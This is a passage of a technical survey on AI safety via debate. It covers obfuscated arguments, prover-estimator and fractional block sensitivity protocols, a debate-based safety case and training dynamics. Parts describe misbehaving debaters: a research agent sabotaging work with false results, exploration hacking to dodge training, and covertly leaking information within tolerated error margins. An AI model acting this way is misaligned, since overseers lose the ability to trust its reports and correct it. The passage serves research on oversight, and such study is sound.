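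If "the iceberg" means only the ice, it does displace more water, but the tub doesn't overflow, because the air no longer takes up any space below the surface. If it means the ice and the air together, displacing more water would make the tub overflow, but the amount displaced doesn't increase. The dishonest debater could mean only the ice when defending the increase, and the ice and air together when defending the overflow.

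The honest debater had trouble explaining the ambiguity within the 250-character limit. With cross-examination, it can ask an earlier copy of its opponent which meaning applies, then attack whichever step is false under that meaning. If copies give different answers, the honest debater shows the judge the contradiction.

Nobody can copy a person, so Barnes and colleagues proposed two substitutes. If an answer surprises the opponent, the debaters can replay the debate from the original statement. Alternatively, a teammate who has seen the debate only up to that statement can answer.

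The same idea explains why cross-examination makes formal debate more powerful. In the halving game for a long simulation, Bob must give the state at the midpoint. If that state is too large for the transcript, he can only describe it vaguely, and Alice can't tell which half contains the error. With cross-examination, she can ask copies of Bob from the start of the debate about any single digit of any state. If the copies answer consistently, they commit him as firmly as writing everything out would. This works only if Alice can predict the copies' answers and find an error in an enormous computation, so the theorem again assumes unlimited computing power.

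### A flaw that neither side can find

Barnes once played both sides of a debate about which of two pipes would squirt water farther. She was confident that without friction the distances had to be equal, since otherwise one could build a perpetual motion machine. But as the dishonest debater, she could use Bernoulli's principle (pressure is lower where a fluid flows faster) to argue that the distances differed. She was fairly sure this argument was wrong, but as the honest debater she couldn't find the mistake.

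This can happen even in the addition game if the debaters can add short lists exactly but can only estimate long ones. Suppose a list consists of 1,024 short blocks, and both debaters happen to know the total. Bob claims a total that is 8 too high. He estimates the two halves and raises both figures so that they add up to his claim. Each is then about 4 too high, too little for Alice to detect with her own estimates. She has to guess which half to dispute, and each time the half she picks contains, on average, half of the remaining error. After ten halvings only one block is left, and the chance that Bob's figure for it is wrong is about 8/1,024, or less than 1%.

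Barnes and Christiano call an argument obfuscated when a few bad steps make it invalid but it is too long for either side to find them.

They also show how to build one in formal logic. To defend a false claim P, Bob picks a statement B that both sides think is 50% likely to be true. He then replaces P with two subclaims that together imply it:

| | "B implies P" | "(B implies P) implies P" |
|---|---|---|
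| P is true | true | true |
| P is false, B is true | false | true |
| P is false, B is false | true | false |

If P is false, exactly one of the subclaims is false, and Alice has an even chance of guessing which. Bob can split both again, using new statements. After seven rounds he has 128 subclaims, one of which is false. The subclaims get longer with each split and no easier to judge, so the construction only shows how to hide an error. In ordinary language, Bob would choose subclaims that also sound like steps in an honest argument.

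Barnes and Christiano thought they could build such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws, so it is uncertain how well the flaws were hidden.

### Whether to trust a large argument

Suppose Bob supports a false "yes" with 100 subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and the judge has time to check one. If Alice challenges a subclaim at random, she finds the false one 1% of the time. She would need 50 checks for an even chance.

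Now suppose that "yes" and all 100 subclaims are true. The judge sees much the same debate. Bob presents 100 plausible steps, Alice says that one of them is probably wrong, and the step she challenges turns out to be right.

The judge therefore needs a general policy for arguments of this size. Suppose a win is worth +1 and a loss −1, and Bob can concede that the answer is "no" and get 0.

| Judge's policy | Bob's payoff for a true "yes" | Bob's payoff for a false "yes" | What Bob says at equilibrium |
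|---|---|---|---|
| trust the argument unless the checked step is false | +1 | +0.98 | always "yes" |
| distrust any argument too large to check in full | −1 | −1 | always "no" |

The trusting judge gets the wrong answer whenever "yes" is false, and the distrustful judge gets the wrong answer whenever it is true.

A much larger penalty could help in this simple case. If a false step cost Bob 100 points, a false "yes" would lose him 0.01 points on average. But if the judge wrongly rejected one true step in a hundred, a true "yes" would lose him just as much. The right penalty depends on both the number of flaws and the judge's error rate, and the judge may not know either.

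Random checks work better for arguments that are short or can survive a few mistakes. If the conclusion fails only when at least ten of the 100 subclaims are false, then whenever it fails, seven random checks have a better than even chance of finding a false subclaim. Barnes and Christiano doubt that such arguments can justify many important decisions. One of their honest physics arguments had about 30 steps when less than half of it was written out. The opponent gave one of these steps a 96% chance of being right, while the honest debater gave it almost 100%. The judge can hardly tell these figures apart, but if every step had only a 96% chance, all 30 would be right only 29% of the time.

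The judge could do better by knowing which kinds of flaw are easy to find. Barnes and Christiano illustrate this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit product of two large primes. Bob claims that RSA-2048 has no prime factor below some number X and none above X. Alice shows that a standard test finds the number composite, and gives a proof that the test is reliable. She knows that one of Bob's two claims is false but can't tell which, and Bob can likewise say that some step of her proof is false but that he can't tell which. But she may be able to convince the judge that a mistake in her proof would be much easier to find than the factors. If so, Bob's failure to find a mistake is evidence for her, while her failure to find the factors is no evidence for him.

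This defence is harder to use in the physics debates. An expert may distrust an argument because similar approaches have gone badly before. That can be a good reason, but it comes from experience with many past problems, which the expert can't easily turn into steps that a layperson can check.

### When there is always another reply

A liar can also avoid defeat by answering every objection. In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, Abram Demski assumes that every bad argument has a refutation a person would accept, and looks for a scoring rule that makes debaters concede rather than keep lying. The judge assesses each reply immediately, as if no one would answer it. If a reply seems to refute the previous statement, the debater who made it gains 1 point and the opponent loses 2. A debater who concedes gains no points for doing so.

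In his example, someone asks what to do with $100 they have found. One AI system suggests buying a kitten. The other objects that the person might have to move somewhere that doesn't allow pets, and suggests doughnuts for colleagues. The first replies that a friend would take the kitten and that the colleagues are too health-conscious for doughnuts. The second concedes. Each system gains 1 point and loses 2, so both finish on −1.

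The larger loss is meant to discourage a debater from lying in the hope of having the last word. Suppose the debate ends with probability p after each reply, and otherwise an honest opponent refutes the lie. If a refutation cost only 1 point, as in a zero-sum game, a lie would earn

1 − (1 − p) = p

on average, which is more than conceding earns. With a loss of 2 points it earns

1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1

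which is negative if p is below 1/2. Honesty is then an equilibrium, because an honest refutation leads the opponent to concede.

But there may also be dishonest equilibria. Suppose the liar can answer an honest refutation convincingly with probability r. If we ignore the chance that the debate ends, refuting the lie earns the honest debater 1 − 2r on average. If r is above 1/2, the honest debater does better by conceding, and the lie goes unrefuted. In the comments on the post, Rohin Shah objected that this is worse than zero-sum debate, where the other side would at least refute the lie.

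Shah also argued that in the worst case, where every statement, honest or not, has a convincing reply, no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts can make honesty the only equilibrium, because the debaters get no signal that separates honest statements from dishonest ones. Demski accepted that a judge then can't tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one, and conceded that he had given little argument for preferring a non-zero-sum score. He still hoped that convincing lies would be harder to find than honest replies, so that training might favour honesty. Shah preferred to assume that some honest arguments have no convincing dishonest reply. If such arguments end before the debate does, the honest side gets the last word, and an ordinary zero-sum score is enough.

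Demski also discusses Kovařík's objection to scores that aren't zero-sum. Suppose pointing out a subtle flaw would raise a debater's chance of winning by 5 percentage points but carry a 10% risk of confusing the judge. If both sides lose when the judge is confused, the debater may keep quiet about the flaw. But Demski's game doesn't require anyone to lie, so if developers could detect lies inside the systems, they could penalise both debaters for lying. In a zero-sum debate with turn-taking, the same penalty might prevent the second debater from opposing a true answer at all.

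### Limiting the honest side's work

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters are limited to polynomial time, debate is trustworthy only for questions in the class MA. MA is like NP, except that the computer checking the proof may make random choices and has a small chance of error. In practice, the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument.

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2024), released in 2023, gave the first formal answer to the problem that works within this limit. It treats human judgment as a black box that answers short yes-or-no questions. The debaters predict its answers, and only the judge consults real people. For a task that takes T steps, the simplest version works like the addition debate in which Bob wrote out all his sums at once. Alice writes out every step, including her predictions of any human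 judgments. The judge checks only the step that Bob disputes, asking a person if necessary.

With 100 subclaims, the judge still checks only one, but the opponent can now check all 100 and pick out a false one. The honest side's work grows no faster than T log T, and the honest side wins even if the liar has unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments is constant, so raters reviewing a legal contract would see the same small number of sentences however long the contract was.

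The protocol needs an opponent because some of the main theorems about checking a single untrusted prover fail when a computation queries a black box. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) nevertheless develops efficient single-prover protocols for such computations.

People often disagree, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also consider random judgments. In their example, Alice reviews studies of whether caffeine helps students learn and must exclude those with clear flaws. She claims that a person would call one study flawed with probability 3/4. If Bob disputes this, the judge asks many people, and Alice wins if the share who say "flawed" is close enough to 3/4.

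If Bob doesn't dispute the probability, the debaters draw the answer at random. Each chooses a number between 0 and 1 without knowing the other's choice, and they add the two numbers and keep only the fractional part. If they choose 0.7 and 0.6, the result is 0.3, which is below 3/4, so the answer is "flawed". The result is fair if at least one debater chooses uniformly at random.

Small errors in these probabilities can add up over a long task. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore assume that if each probability changes by at most ε, the probability of the final answer changes by less than Kε. Suppose a task combines 100 yes-or-no answers, and each is wrong 1% of the time. The share of "yes" answers changes by at most about one percentage point. But if the task is to determine whether the number of "yes" answers is odd, the final answer is right only 57% of the time. K is small for tasks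 like estimating the share and large for tasks like checking whether the number is odd.

The judge needs a number of human judgments proportional to K², however long the task is, but the constants are very large. Even when K is 1, the published protocol requires about 20 million judgments of the disputed step, because the judge has to detect an error of 1/600 in Alice's probability. The honest side is then guaranteed to win at least 60% of the time. A majority vote over 101 independent debates would raise that to about 98%.

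Random disagreement is also easier to handle than systematic error, because if most people make the same mistake about a step, the judge will make it too. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open what debate can do when human judgment is wrong on some questions, or when the debaters can predict that judgment only approximately.

Debate also still can't handle tasks whose full argument is too long to write out. A follow-up post, *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024), considers an AI system that solves a problem in T steps, each a shortcut it has learned. If a person can follow each shortcut only when it is broken into T smaller steps, the full argument has T² steps, or a million when T is 1,000. The debaters could expand only the shortcut that Bob disputes, for a total of about 2,000 steps. But if one shortcut gives a wrong answer and neither debater knows which, Bob has to expand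 them all.

The post suggests testing whether Alice can solve the subproblems she claims to have solved. In the factoring example, Bob could multiply two primes of his own and ask a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a certain range. If the copy wrongly says no, Bob can prove it. The test works only if the copy can't tell his planted problem from a real one, and for some problems Bob can't create a suitable example with a known solution. The copy could also say that it doesn't know, which would count against Alice only if the planted problem were known to be about as hard as hers. The researchers had not found a useful way to state that condition formally.

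## Two protocols that let a limited debater find the flaw

In most of the debates so far, the opponent of a false argument must say which step is wrong. If nobody can find that step, the false argument stands. Two newer protocols don't require the opponent to find it. In prover-estimator debate, published in 2025, the opponent only says how likely each step is to be true. In fractional block sensitivity debate, published in October 2026, the opponent picks a step at random, with carefully chosen odds.

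### Probabilities instead of objections

Brown-Cohen and colleagues designed prover-estimator debate as a defence against obfuscated arguments. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question and argues for her answer. Bob, the estimator, makes no arguments. The debate goes like this:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. A random draw with that probability produces a yes or a no. Alice receives a small opening payment if it matches her answer.
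2. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too low, too high or about right.
3. Alice splits the claim into subclaims. Bob gives a probability to every combination of true and false subclaims, which also fixes a probability for each subclaim on its own.
4. A random draw picks one of these combinations, which makes the current claim either true (1) or false (0). If Alice said "too low", she receives this result minus Bob's earlier probability for the claim. If she said "too high", she receives the same amount with the sign reversed.
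5. Alice picks one subclaim. It becomes the current claim, and they go back to step 2.
6. When a claim is simple enough, a person judges it, and the verdict takes the place of the random draw.

Bob loses whatever Alice receives. Step 4 tests whether his probabilities for the subclaims agree with what he said about the claim, and step 6 tests whether he agrees with the person. In the last step, a fresh copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate supplies the evidence, so she can't adapt it to how the debate went.

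The payments grow by a constant factor ρ from each level to the next, and the last can be as large as 1. With ρ = 4 and a single split, the payment is 1/16 at the opening, at most 1/4 at the consistency check in step 4, and at most 1 at the person's verdict.

### Why hiding the flaw stops paying

Suppose Alice answers "yes" when the truth is "no", and supports her answer with 100 subclaims that must all hold. One of them is false. Both debaters know that the answer is "no", but neither can find the false subclaim.

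Bob gives "yes" a probability of 0. He says that exactly one subclaim is false and that each is equally likely to be false, so each has a 99% chance of being true. Alice gets no opening payment, because the draw comes out "no". She also gets nothing from the consistency check, because every combination Bob considers possible contains a false subclaim.

Alice now has to pick a subclaim and say how Bob is wrong about it. If she says that 99% is too low, she gains 0.01 in 99 cases out of 100 and loses 0.99 in the other, so she averages 0. She also averages 0 if she says it is too high. A liar with the same argument averaged +0.98 against the trusting judge in the earlier example.

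If Alice knew where the flaw was, she could pick that subclaim, say that 99% was too high, and earn 0.99. But in the proof Bob can consult Alice's strategy, so if she can locate the flaw, he can too, and he gives that subclaim 0% and the others 100%.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues compare this to code review. A reviewer often can't find the bug in a long program but can tell roughly where bugs are likely, and can ask for tests. If the programmer writes code so tangled that neither can find the fault, the reviewer gives it a low probability of being correct, and the programmer can't show that this estimate is unreasonable.

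### Why a true argument has to be robust

Bob could use the same numbers against an honest argument. Suppose all 100 subclaims are true, and so is the answer "yes". Bob still assigns a probability of 0% to "yes" and 99% to each subclaim. Alice's best move is to pick any subclaim and say "too low", which earns her 0.01. If Bob had been honest, he would have lost the opening payment of 0.0625, so he does better by lying.

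Alice needs an argument that a few small doubts can't overturn. Suppose her claim holds if more than half of twelve published papers support it, and eight do. If Bob says the claim is false, at least two of those eight papers must fail to support it in every combination he considers possible. However he spreads the doubt, he has to give at least one of the eight a probability of 75% or lower. Alice picks that paper, says "too low", and scores at least 0.25. If Bob instead gives accurate probabilities for the papers, they contradict his answer about the claim, and he loses 0.25 in the consistency check.

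| Alice's argument for "yes" | Bob's probabilities | Alice's average payoff |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 12 papers, true | honest | 0.0625 |
| 8 of 12 papers, true | claim 0%, the eight papers 75% each | 0.25 |
| 8 of 12 papers, true | claim 0%, papers accurate | 0.25 |
| 100 necessary subclaims, all true | claim 0%, subclaims 99% each | 0.01 |
| 100 necessary subclaims, one false | claim 0%, subclaims 99% each | 0 |

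The papers differ from the 100 subclaims in a property called stability. A split is ρ-stable if, for every ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρε whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε. For the twelve papers ρ is 4, and for the 100 necessary subclaims it is 100. The payments grow by the same factor ρ so that an honest Alice recovers more than she lost at earlier levels when Bob's probabilities are finally compared with the truth.

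An early version of the paper defined stability through conditional probabilities, and its main theorem was wrong. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found and fixed the error, and joined as authors. The corrected definition uses the separate probability that each subclaim is wrong.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues stress that the protocol needs stability to be useful but not to be safe. If Alice has only an unstable argument, Bob can defeat it whether or not her answer is true, so the judge may reject a true answer but doesn't reward a false one. They think this is reasonable when people's judgments are imprecise, since an argument that depends on every one of many such judgments deserves suspicion.

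Some of the arguments that first raised the problem have a high ρ. If every step of the 30-step physics argument is necessary, ρ is at least 30, and a protocol set for ρ = 4 doesn't protect the argument's author from a dishonest Bob. Mathematical proofs have the same structure. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest that debaters could give mathematical subclaims as formal proofs in Lean, a language whose proofs a computer can check, and debate only claims that rest on many pieces of noisy evidence. They don't know how many important questions have stable arguments, or whether some other protocol could work without them.

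### A Bob who is right on average

Alice must also be able to answer every subclaim in her argument correctly. If she can, and the argument is stable, her honest strategy works against any Bob, however much computing power he has. Bob's guarantee is the weaker Stackelberg type. For each strategy Alice might use, some Bob with limited resources keeps her from gaining by lying, but a different strategy may need a different Bob.

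To prove that such a Bob exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues fix Alice's strategy and build Bob's probabilities in stages. They start by giving every combination of answers the same probability. Then they look for a test that can tell Bob's probabilities from the true answers, on average over the questions, by consulting Alice a few times. If they find one, they shift the probabilities to reduce the difference it detects, then look for another. After a limited number of shifts no such test remains, so Alice can't gain by calling Bob's probabilities too high or too low.

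Each shift depends on what Alice can detect, so she has to commit first. For the same reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating Bob several times for each update to Alice during training, so that she learns from debates in which he has nearly adapted to her current strategy.

Nobody can carry out the construction, because every shift uses the true answers. It shows that a suitable Bob exists and limits how large he needs to be, but training has to find him some other way. The limit is also high, because Bob has to give a probability to every combination, which adds a factor of q × 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims in a split. For twelve papers this factor is about 825 billion. The theory treats q as a small constant, so the example with 100 subclaims illustrates the incentive, but its q is far too large for Bob to be a practical size. A liar restricted to splits of two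 can hide a flaw just as well by splitting many times.

The guarantee holds on average over questions, not for each one. Suppose 100 questions look alike to both debaters, and Alice answers "yes" to all of them and is right on 90. Bob gives "yes" a 90% probability each time. The opening draw then matches her answer 90% of the time whether or not she is right, so a wrong answer can get as much reward as a right one. But her average opening reward is 90% of the maximum, and she can raise it only by being right more often.

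The equilibrium theorem uses this to limit Alice's errors. For a chosen ε, she is right on more than 1 − 5ε of the questions at every approximate Stackelberg equilibrium in which she leads. The conditions are strict when the debate is deep. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees that Alice is right on more than 95% of questions only if stability fails for at most 2.4 questions in a million, at most 2.4 in a million have subclaims she can't answer, and each player is within 0.0000024 of its best possible payoff.

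Honest answers earn Alice at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on average, or 1/4,096 here, where d is the number of levels. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that developers could use her average payoff to check whether training has worked, since it falls below this threshold if she is often wrong. The developers would have to average over many debates to see the difference, because the last payment alone can be as large as 1.

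### Picking a step at random

Li and colleagues keep Alice's task of splitting claims and simplify Bob's. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and says whether each is true, and her answers must together imply the claim. Bob can then show that small errors in her answers could overturn the conclusion too easily, in which case Alice loses at once. Otherwise he picks a subclaim, and Alice has to defend her answer to it by splitting it again. After d levels, a person judges the last subclaim, and Alice wins if her answer to it was right.

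Their example is an AI system that has carried out a social science study and claims that a statistical assumption is justified because most of the field's published papers are sound and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers and Alice says that 66 of them are sound and support the assumption. If the claim about most papers is false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of the 66. Bob doesn't have to know which ones. If he picks one of the 66 at random, the chance that she is wrong about it is at least 17/66, slightly more than 1/4.

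If Alice says that only 50 papers support the assumption, a single wrong answer makes her claim false. Bob would have to check all 50 to be sure of finding it.

| Papers that Alice says support the claim | Wrong answers, at least, if the claim is false | Bob's chance of picking one |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1 | 2% |
| 55 | 6 | 11% |
| 66 | 17 | 26% |
| 80 | 31 | 39% |
| 99 | 50 | 51% |

The rules set the lowest acceptable chance in advance. If it is 1/4, Alice needs at least 66 papers, so with 50 she loses because her argument is too sensitive. She also loses if she truthfully says that 60 papers support the assumption. In that case, her loss shows only that she had no robust argument, and the assumption may still be justified.

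### Fractional block sensitivity

A majority of equal papers is a simple case, because Bob can treat all the supporting papers alike. In general, he needs to know which subclaims matter most. He gives each subclaim a weight of 0 or more, so that the weights in any set of subclaims whose errors would reverse the conclusion add up to at least 1. He chooses the weights that do this with the smallest total across all subclaims. That total is the fractional block sensitivity, the same number ρ that measures stability in prover-estimator debate.

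When eight of twelve papers support a claim, any two errors among the eight can reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each of the eight a weight of 1/2 and each of the other four a weight of 0, for a total of 4. When 100 subclaims must all hold, each needs a weight of 1, so the total is 100.

The weights can also be unequal. Suppose a claim holds only if a measuring instrument was properly calibrated and more than half of twelve papers support it. Alice says that the calibration was sound and that eight papers support the claim. An error about the calibration alone would make her wrong, so the calibration gets a weight of 1. The eight papers get 1/2 each, for a total of 5.

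Bob picks each subclaim with a probability equal to its weight divided by the total weight, so he asks about the calibration with probability 1/5 and about each of the eight papers with probability 1/10. If Alice's claim is false, then either the calibration was faulty or at least two of the papers fail. Either way, Bob has at least a 1/5 chance of picking a wrong answer.

The same reasoning works for any split. If a claim is false but Alice's answers imply it, some of those answers must be wrong, and correcting them would reverse the conclusion. The wrong answers therefore have a total weight of at least 1, and all the answers together have a weight of at most ρ, so Bob picks a wrong one with probability at least 1/ρ.

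Alice then has to defend a wrong answer at the next level, where Bob again has a chance of at least 1/ρ. After d levels the person sees a subclaim that Alice got wrong with a probability of at least

ρ⁻ᵈ

With ρ = 4 and five levels, this is 1 in 1,024. If each level splits a claim into 99 papers or other pieces of evidence, the full argument has 99⁵, or about 9.5 billion, subclaims at the bottom. If the argument isn't stable, just one of these might be wrong, and someone picking at random would have to hit it. In a stable argument, the errors can't be this rare, because many subclaims must be wrong before the conclusion is.

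### Repeating the debate

A chance of 1 in 1,024 is still small, so the debaters argue the same question many times. Catching a false answer with 95% probability takes about 3,070 runs. Li and colleagues use a number of runs proportional to ρᵈ log n, where n is the length of the question, so that a liar is less likely to go undetected as questions get longer. For a question a million characters long, about 14,000 runs reduce a liar's chance of going undetected to one in a million.

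If the person's verdicts are always correct, an honest Alice wins every run, so the judge can rule against her after a single loss. But if the person wrongly rejected one true subclaim in 1,000, an honest Alice would lose at least one of 3,070 runs about 95% of the time. The judge could ask several more people before ruling against her, which would correct random slips but not a mistake that most people make.

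Each run also uses one human judgment, so the method is cheap only in comparison with the 9.5 billion.

### Why honesty is the best policy on each question

In prover-estimator debate, Bob's best probabilities depend on what Alice can detect, but here he only has to calculate the weights and follow them. The weights depend on the structure of the argument and the answers Alice has stated, both of which he can see. He doesn't need to know her strategy, solve any subclaim or suspect any particular answer. If her original answer is false, his chance in each run is at least ρ⁻ᵈ whatever she does.

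Alice doesn't need to know Bob's strategy either. If her answer is true and she has a stable argument for it, she gives correct answers throughout and can't lose, whatever Bob picks. Honest play is therefore dominant for both debaters on each question separately. Among the 100 questions that looked alike, the ten wrong answers would no longer earn as much as the right ones. Even in a single run, a true answer always wins, while a false one wins at most 1,023 times in 1,024, and repetition widens this gap.

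| | Prover-estimator debate | Fractional block sensitivity debate |
|---|---|---|
| Who picks the next subclaim | Alice | Bob, at random |
| What Bob has to supply | probabilities that Alice can't improve on | weights that show how much each subclaim matters |
| What the person's verdict tests | Bob's probability | Alice's answer |
| Equilibrium | Stackelberg, with Alice leading | dominant strategies |
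| Guarantee against false answers | on average over questions | on each question |

Both protocols cover the same kinds of problem. Alice still needs a stable argument and must still be able to answer every subclaim she uses. The change doesn't help an expert who knows the right answer from long experience but can't break it down into such subclaims.

### A limit on every protocol of this kind

Li and colleagues also prove that nobody can do much better without knowing more about how people judge. Suppose every split in an argument has a sensitivity of at least ρ. A checker who wants to be right with a probability of at least 1 − ε, whatever the human judgments turn out to be, must then ask for at least

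(1 − 2ε)ρᵈ

human judgments. With ρ = 4, five levels and ε = 5%, that is 922, compared with the 3,070 runs above. The limit applies to the particular argument and not just to the worst one of its type.

The proof is generous to the checker. It supposes that Bob is honest, that he and the judge work together, and that they can see the whole argument in advance and choose each question in the light of earlier answers. Whichever subclaims they tend to check, there is some set of bottom-level subclaims that they seldom look at and whose reversal would change the final conclusion. If those subclaims are wrong, the checker will usually see exactly what it would have seen if they were right. (The bottom-level subclaims must all put different questions to the human judge, since otherwise one judgment could settle many of them.)

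In the 2024 protocol, Alice writes out every step and the judge may ask for only one human judgment. That doesn't contradict this result, because the limit also counts Bob's consultations, and Bob must check every step.

The limit assumes that the protocol treats human judgment as a black box, so a protocol that doesn't might do better. Interactive proofs in computer science become much more powerful when the checker can use the formula behind the answers. Li and colleagues think it implausible that anybody could use human judgment this way, because that would in effect mean reading the code that implements it. They hope that a weaker assumption about human judgment might help, or that a protocol might use Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

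Stability also makes Bob unnecessary in some cases. *How to Avoid Debate* gives single-prover protocols for computations whose result stays the same despite errors in a small share of the human judgments. If a false result requires errors in at least a tenth of the judgments, checking one at random finds an error at least a tenth of the time. Li and colleagues describe this as the special case of their condition in which all the weights are equal. But the single-prover method requires the full computation to be written out at the start, while Alice can produce her splits during the debate.

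### What a safety case would still have to show

Showing that an AI system trained on a debate game is safe takes more than a proof about the game. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what else a developer would need. A safety case sets out claims and evidence that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. They wrote theirs with prover-estimator debate in mind, for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it by reporting false results. The agent works in an offline datacentre for about twelve hours at a time and sends back a paper, after which the developers reset the datacentre.

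The developer would have to defend four claims:

- Training has reached an approximate global equilibrium of the debate game.
- At every such equilibrium, the agent gives wrong answers in no more than a stated share of cases.
- The share of wrong answers stays within a limit while the agent is in use, because the developers keep training it on debates about its work.
- The agent can't do unacceptable harm with that many errors.

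The last claim must hold even if the agent's errors are the most harmful ones available. If the agent takes 1,000 actions and errs in 1% of them, the developer must show that ten deliberately chosen bad actions couldn't sabotage the research. The sketch therefore covers only settings where a few mistakes do little damage.

The first claim needs more than evidence that the models have stopped improving, because training could stop at a local equilibrium, where no small change helps either model but a very different strategy would. Buhl and colleagues worry most about exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying a strategy so that training can't reinforce it. For instance, Bob might never raise a strong kind of objection because he doesn't want people to learn of it. The developers would then see both models' rewards level off, as they would at a true equilibrium.

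The developer therefore needs evidence that no large reward remains unexplored. One suggestion is to hold Alice fixed and train Bob further. If her reward hardly falls, Bob probably hadn't missed a much better reply. Other suggestions are to use a separate model to predict the returns from further exploration, or to look for signs of avoidance inside the system. Buhl and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how to get robust guarantees and call this a major gap.

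There is also little evidence that ordinary training methods can find the equilibrium in a reasonable time. Efficient methods exist for Stackelberg games whose strategies fit in a table, but language models have far too many strategies for that. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) report that small language models trained on prover-estimator debate ended up with degenerate strategies instead. Li and colleagues expect their protocol to be easier to train, but report no experiments.

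### Whether the human judgments are good enough

Both proofs treat the person's verdict as the truth. Buhl and colleagues separate this assumption from the protocol by imagining a process that would take too much work to run, in which debaters make every possible argument and counterargument and people judge every branch. A good protocol gives nearly the same answers with a small fraction of the work. If people would still be wrong after the full process, even a protocol that works perfectly will reproduce their error.

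Random errors should average out over training, but systematic ones won't. If people tend to trust a certain kind of chart, Alice can learn to end her arguments with one. In practice, a model that imitates human judges would decide most of the debates, so the developer has to limit both the judges' errors and the model's errors in imitating them. Developers could compare human verdicts with known answers in mathematics, but people who judge proofs well may not judge research plans equally well. Buhl and colleagues expect good human input to be among the hardest parts of the case to establish.

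The person also sees only the last subclaim. Alice could use a term in one sense in one subclaim and another sense elsewhere, as the dishonest debater did with "the iceberg", and each subclaim might look correct on its own. Cross-examination can expose such a switch, but prover-estimator debate doesn't include it at every level. Buhl and colleagues hope a later protocol can combine the two.

The process may also fail to reach a true answer, even when carried out in full, if the only support for that answer is a feel for the subject. Experienced researchers, for example, often know that a project is unpromising but can't derive this from simple premises.

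### Honest play in the service of another aim

Even when the debaters are honest and the verdicts correct, several true arguments may win the same debate. Alice can then decide which to use, how to frame them and in what order to present them. Buhl and colleagues note that debates about whether a research paper is true might miss claims that are accurate but subtly misleading.

*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (Holland, Zhu and Xue, September 2026) formalizes this freedom by giving a debater two objectives. One is the task, such as winning the debate, and the other is some further effect on the judge that the task neither requires nor forbids. The debater looks for the strategy that best serves the second objective while still doing well enough at the first.

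Holland and colleagues give the example of a debater that wants to disclose information the judge never asked for. They study the 2024 protocol for random human judgments, which allows Alice's stated probabilities to be slightly inaccurate because the judge can't measure them exactly. They show that a debater can use this tolerance to convey extra information. The amount in each round can be very small, but over a long debate it can add up to a substantial disclosure while hardly changing the debater's chance of winning. A judge who looked only at the verdict, or at any one statement, would find nothing wrong.

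The result concerns one model of debate and doesn't show that trained systems behave this way. But the same gap can arise in other protocols, because a reward for correct verdicts gives a debater no reason to prefer one winning argument to another. As a partial remedy, Holland and colleagues let the opponent look for small deviations that persist over many rounds instead of testing each statement separately. This leaves less room for disclosure but requires more work from the judge. It limits the strategy they studied but doesn't guarantee that a transcript conveys only the answer.

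## Language models trained to debate before a weaker judge

Proofs about debate describe equilibria, but the strategies that training produces may not be equilibria. Shah expected debaters trained against each other to converge because their game is zero-sum, but no-regret learning supports this only for the average of their strategies.

### What no-regret learning guarantees

A player's regret is how much less they earned than the best single action would have earned in hindsight. Suppose both players in a zero-sum game have reduced their regret to ε per round, and the first player's average payoff is u. Then no action could have earned the first player more than u + ε against the opponent's average strategy, and the opponent couldn't have held the payoff below u − ε against the first player's average strategy. If both adopt their average strategies, neither can gain more than 2ε by switching,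 so the averages approach an equilibrium as ε shrinks.

The strategies themselves may move away from the equilibrium, even with gradual learning. Suppose that after each round of matching pennies, each player adds a quarter of the average payoff from heads to their probability of playing heads, so the probability falls when that payoff is negative. The Matcher starts at 60% and the Mismatcher at 50%.

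| Updates | Matcher's chance of heads | Mismatcher's chance of heads |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 50% |
| 4 | 46% | 35% |
| 7 | 28% | 52% |
| 10 | 48% | 80% |
| 13 | 91% | 61% |

The players' strategies cycle around the equilibrium, where each player shows heads 50% of the time, and move farther from it with each cycle. Averaged over all fourteen strategies, the players show heads 51% and 55% of the time, but the latest Matcher shows heads 91% of the time and is easy to beat. Smaller updates slow the movement away from equilibrium but don't reverse it. To play the average, a developer would have to store every version and pick one at random for each debate.

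A debater also has far more than two actions. If a statement is n bits long, there are N = 2ⁿ possible statements, too many to try one by one. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Playing Large Games with Oracles and AI Debate*, assume instead that each player has an "oracle", a routine that finds the best reply to everything the opponent has played so far. Exact best replies aren't enough, because in the worst case an efficient method that uses them has regret that grows with √N. If the oracle adds random noise to the rewards before it picks a reply, the expected regret over T debates is at most proportional to

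√(T ln N)

For statements of 1,000 bits, ln N is about 693. Ignoring the constant factor, 69,000 debates would reduce the regret per debate to 0.1, with payoffs between 0 and 1 in each debate.

This method needs only the rewards of the game, not known correct answers, whereas the 2024 protocol of Brown-Cohen and colleagues relies on a small number of human judgments that it treats as correct. But the judge's verdicts define the game, so if the judge makes systematic errors, the players can converge to an equilibrium that exploits those errors. Training a language model also gives only an approximation of the oracle, so the guarantee doesn't carry over directly.

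### A generator and a critic trained together

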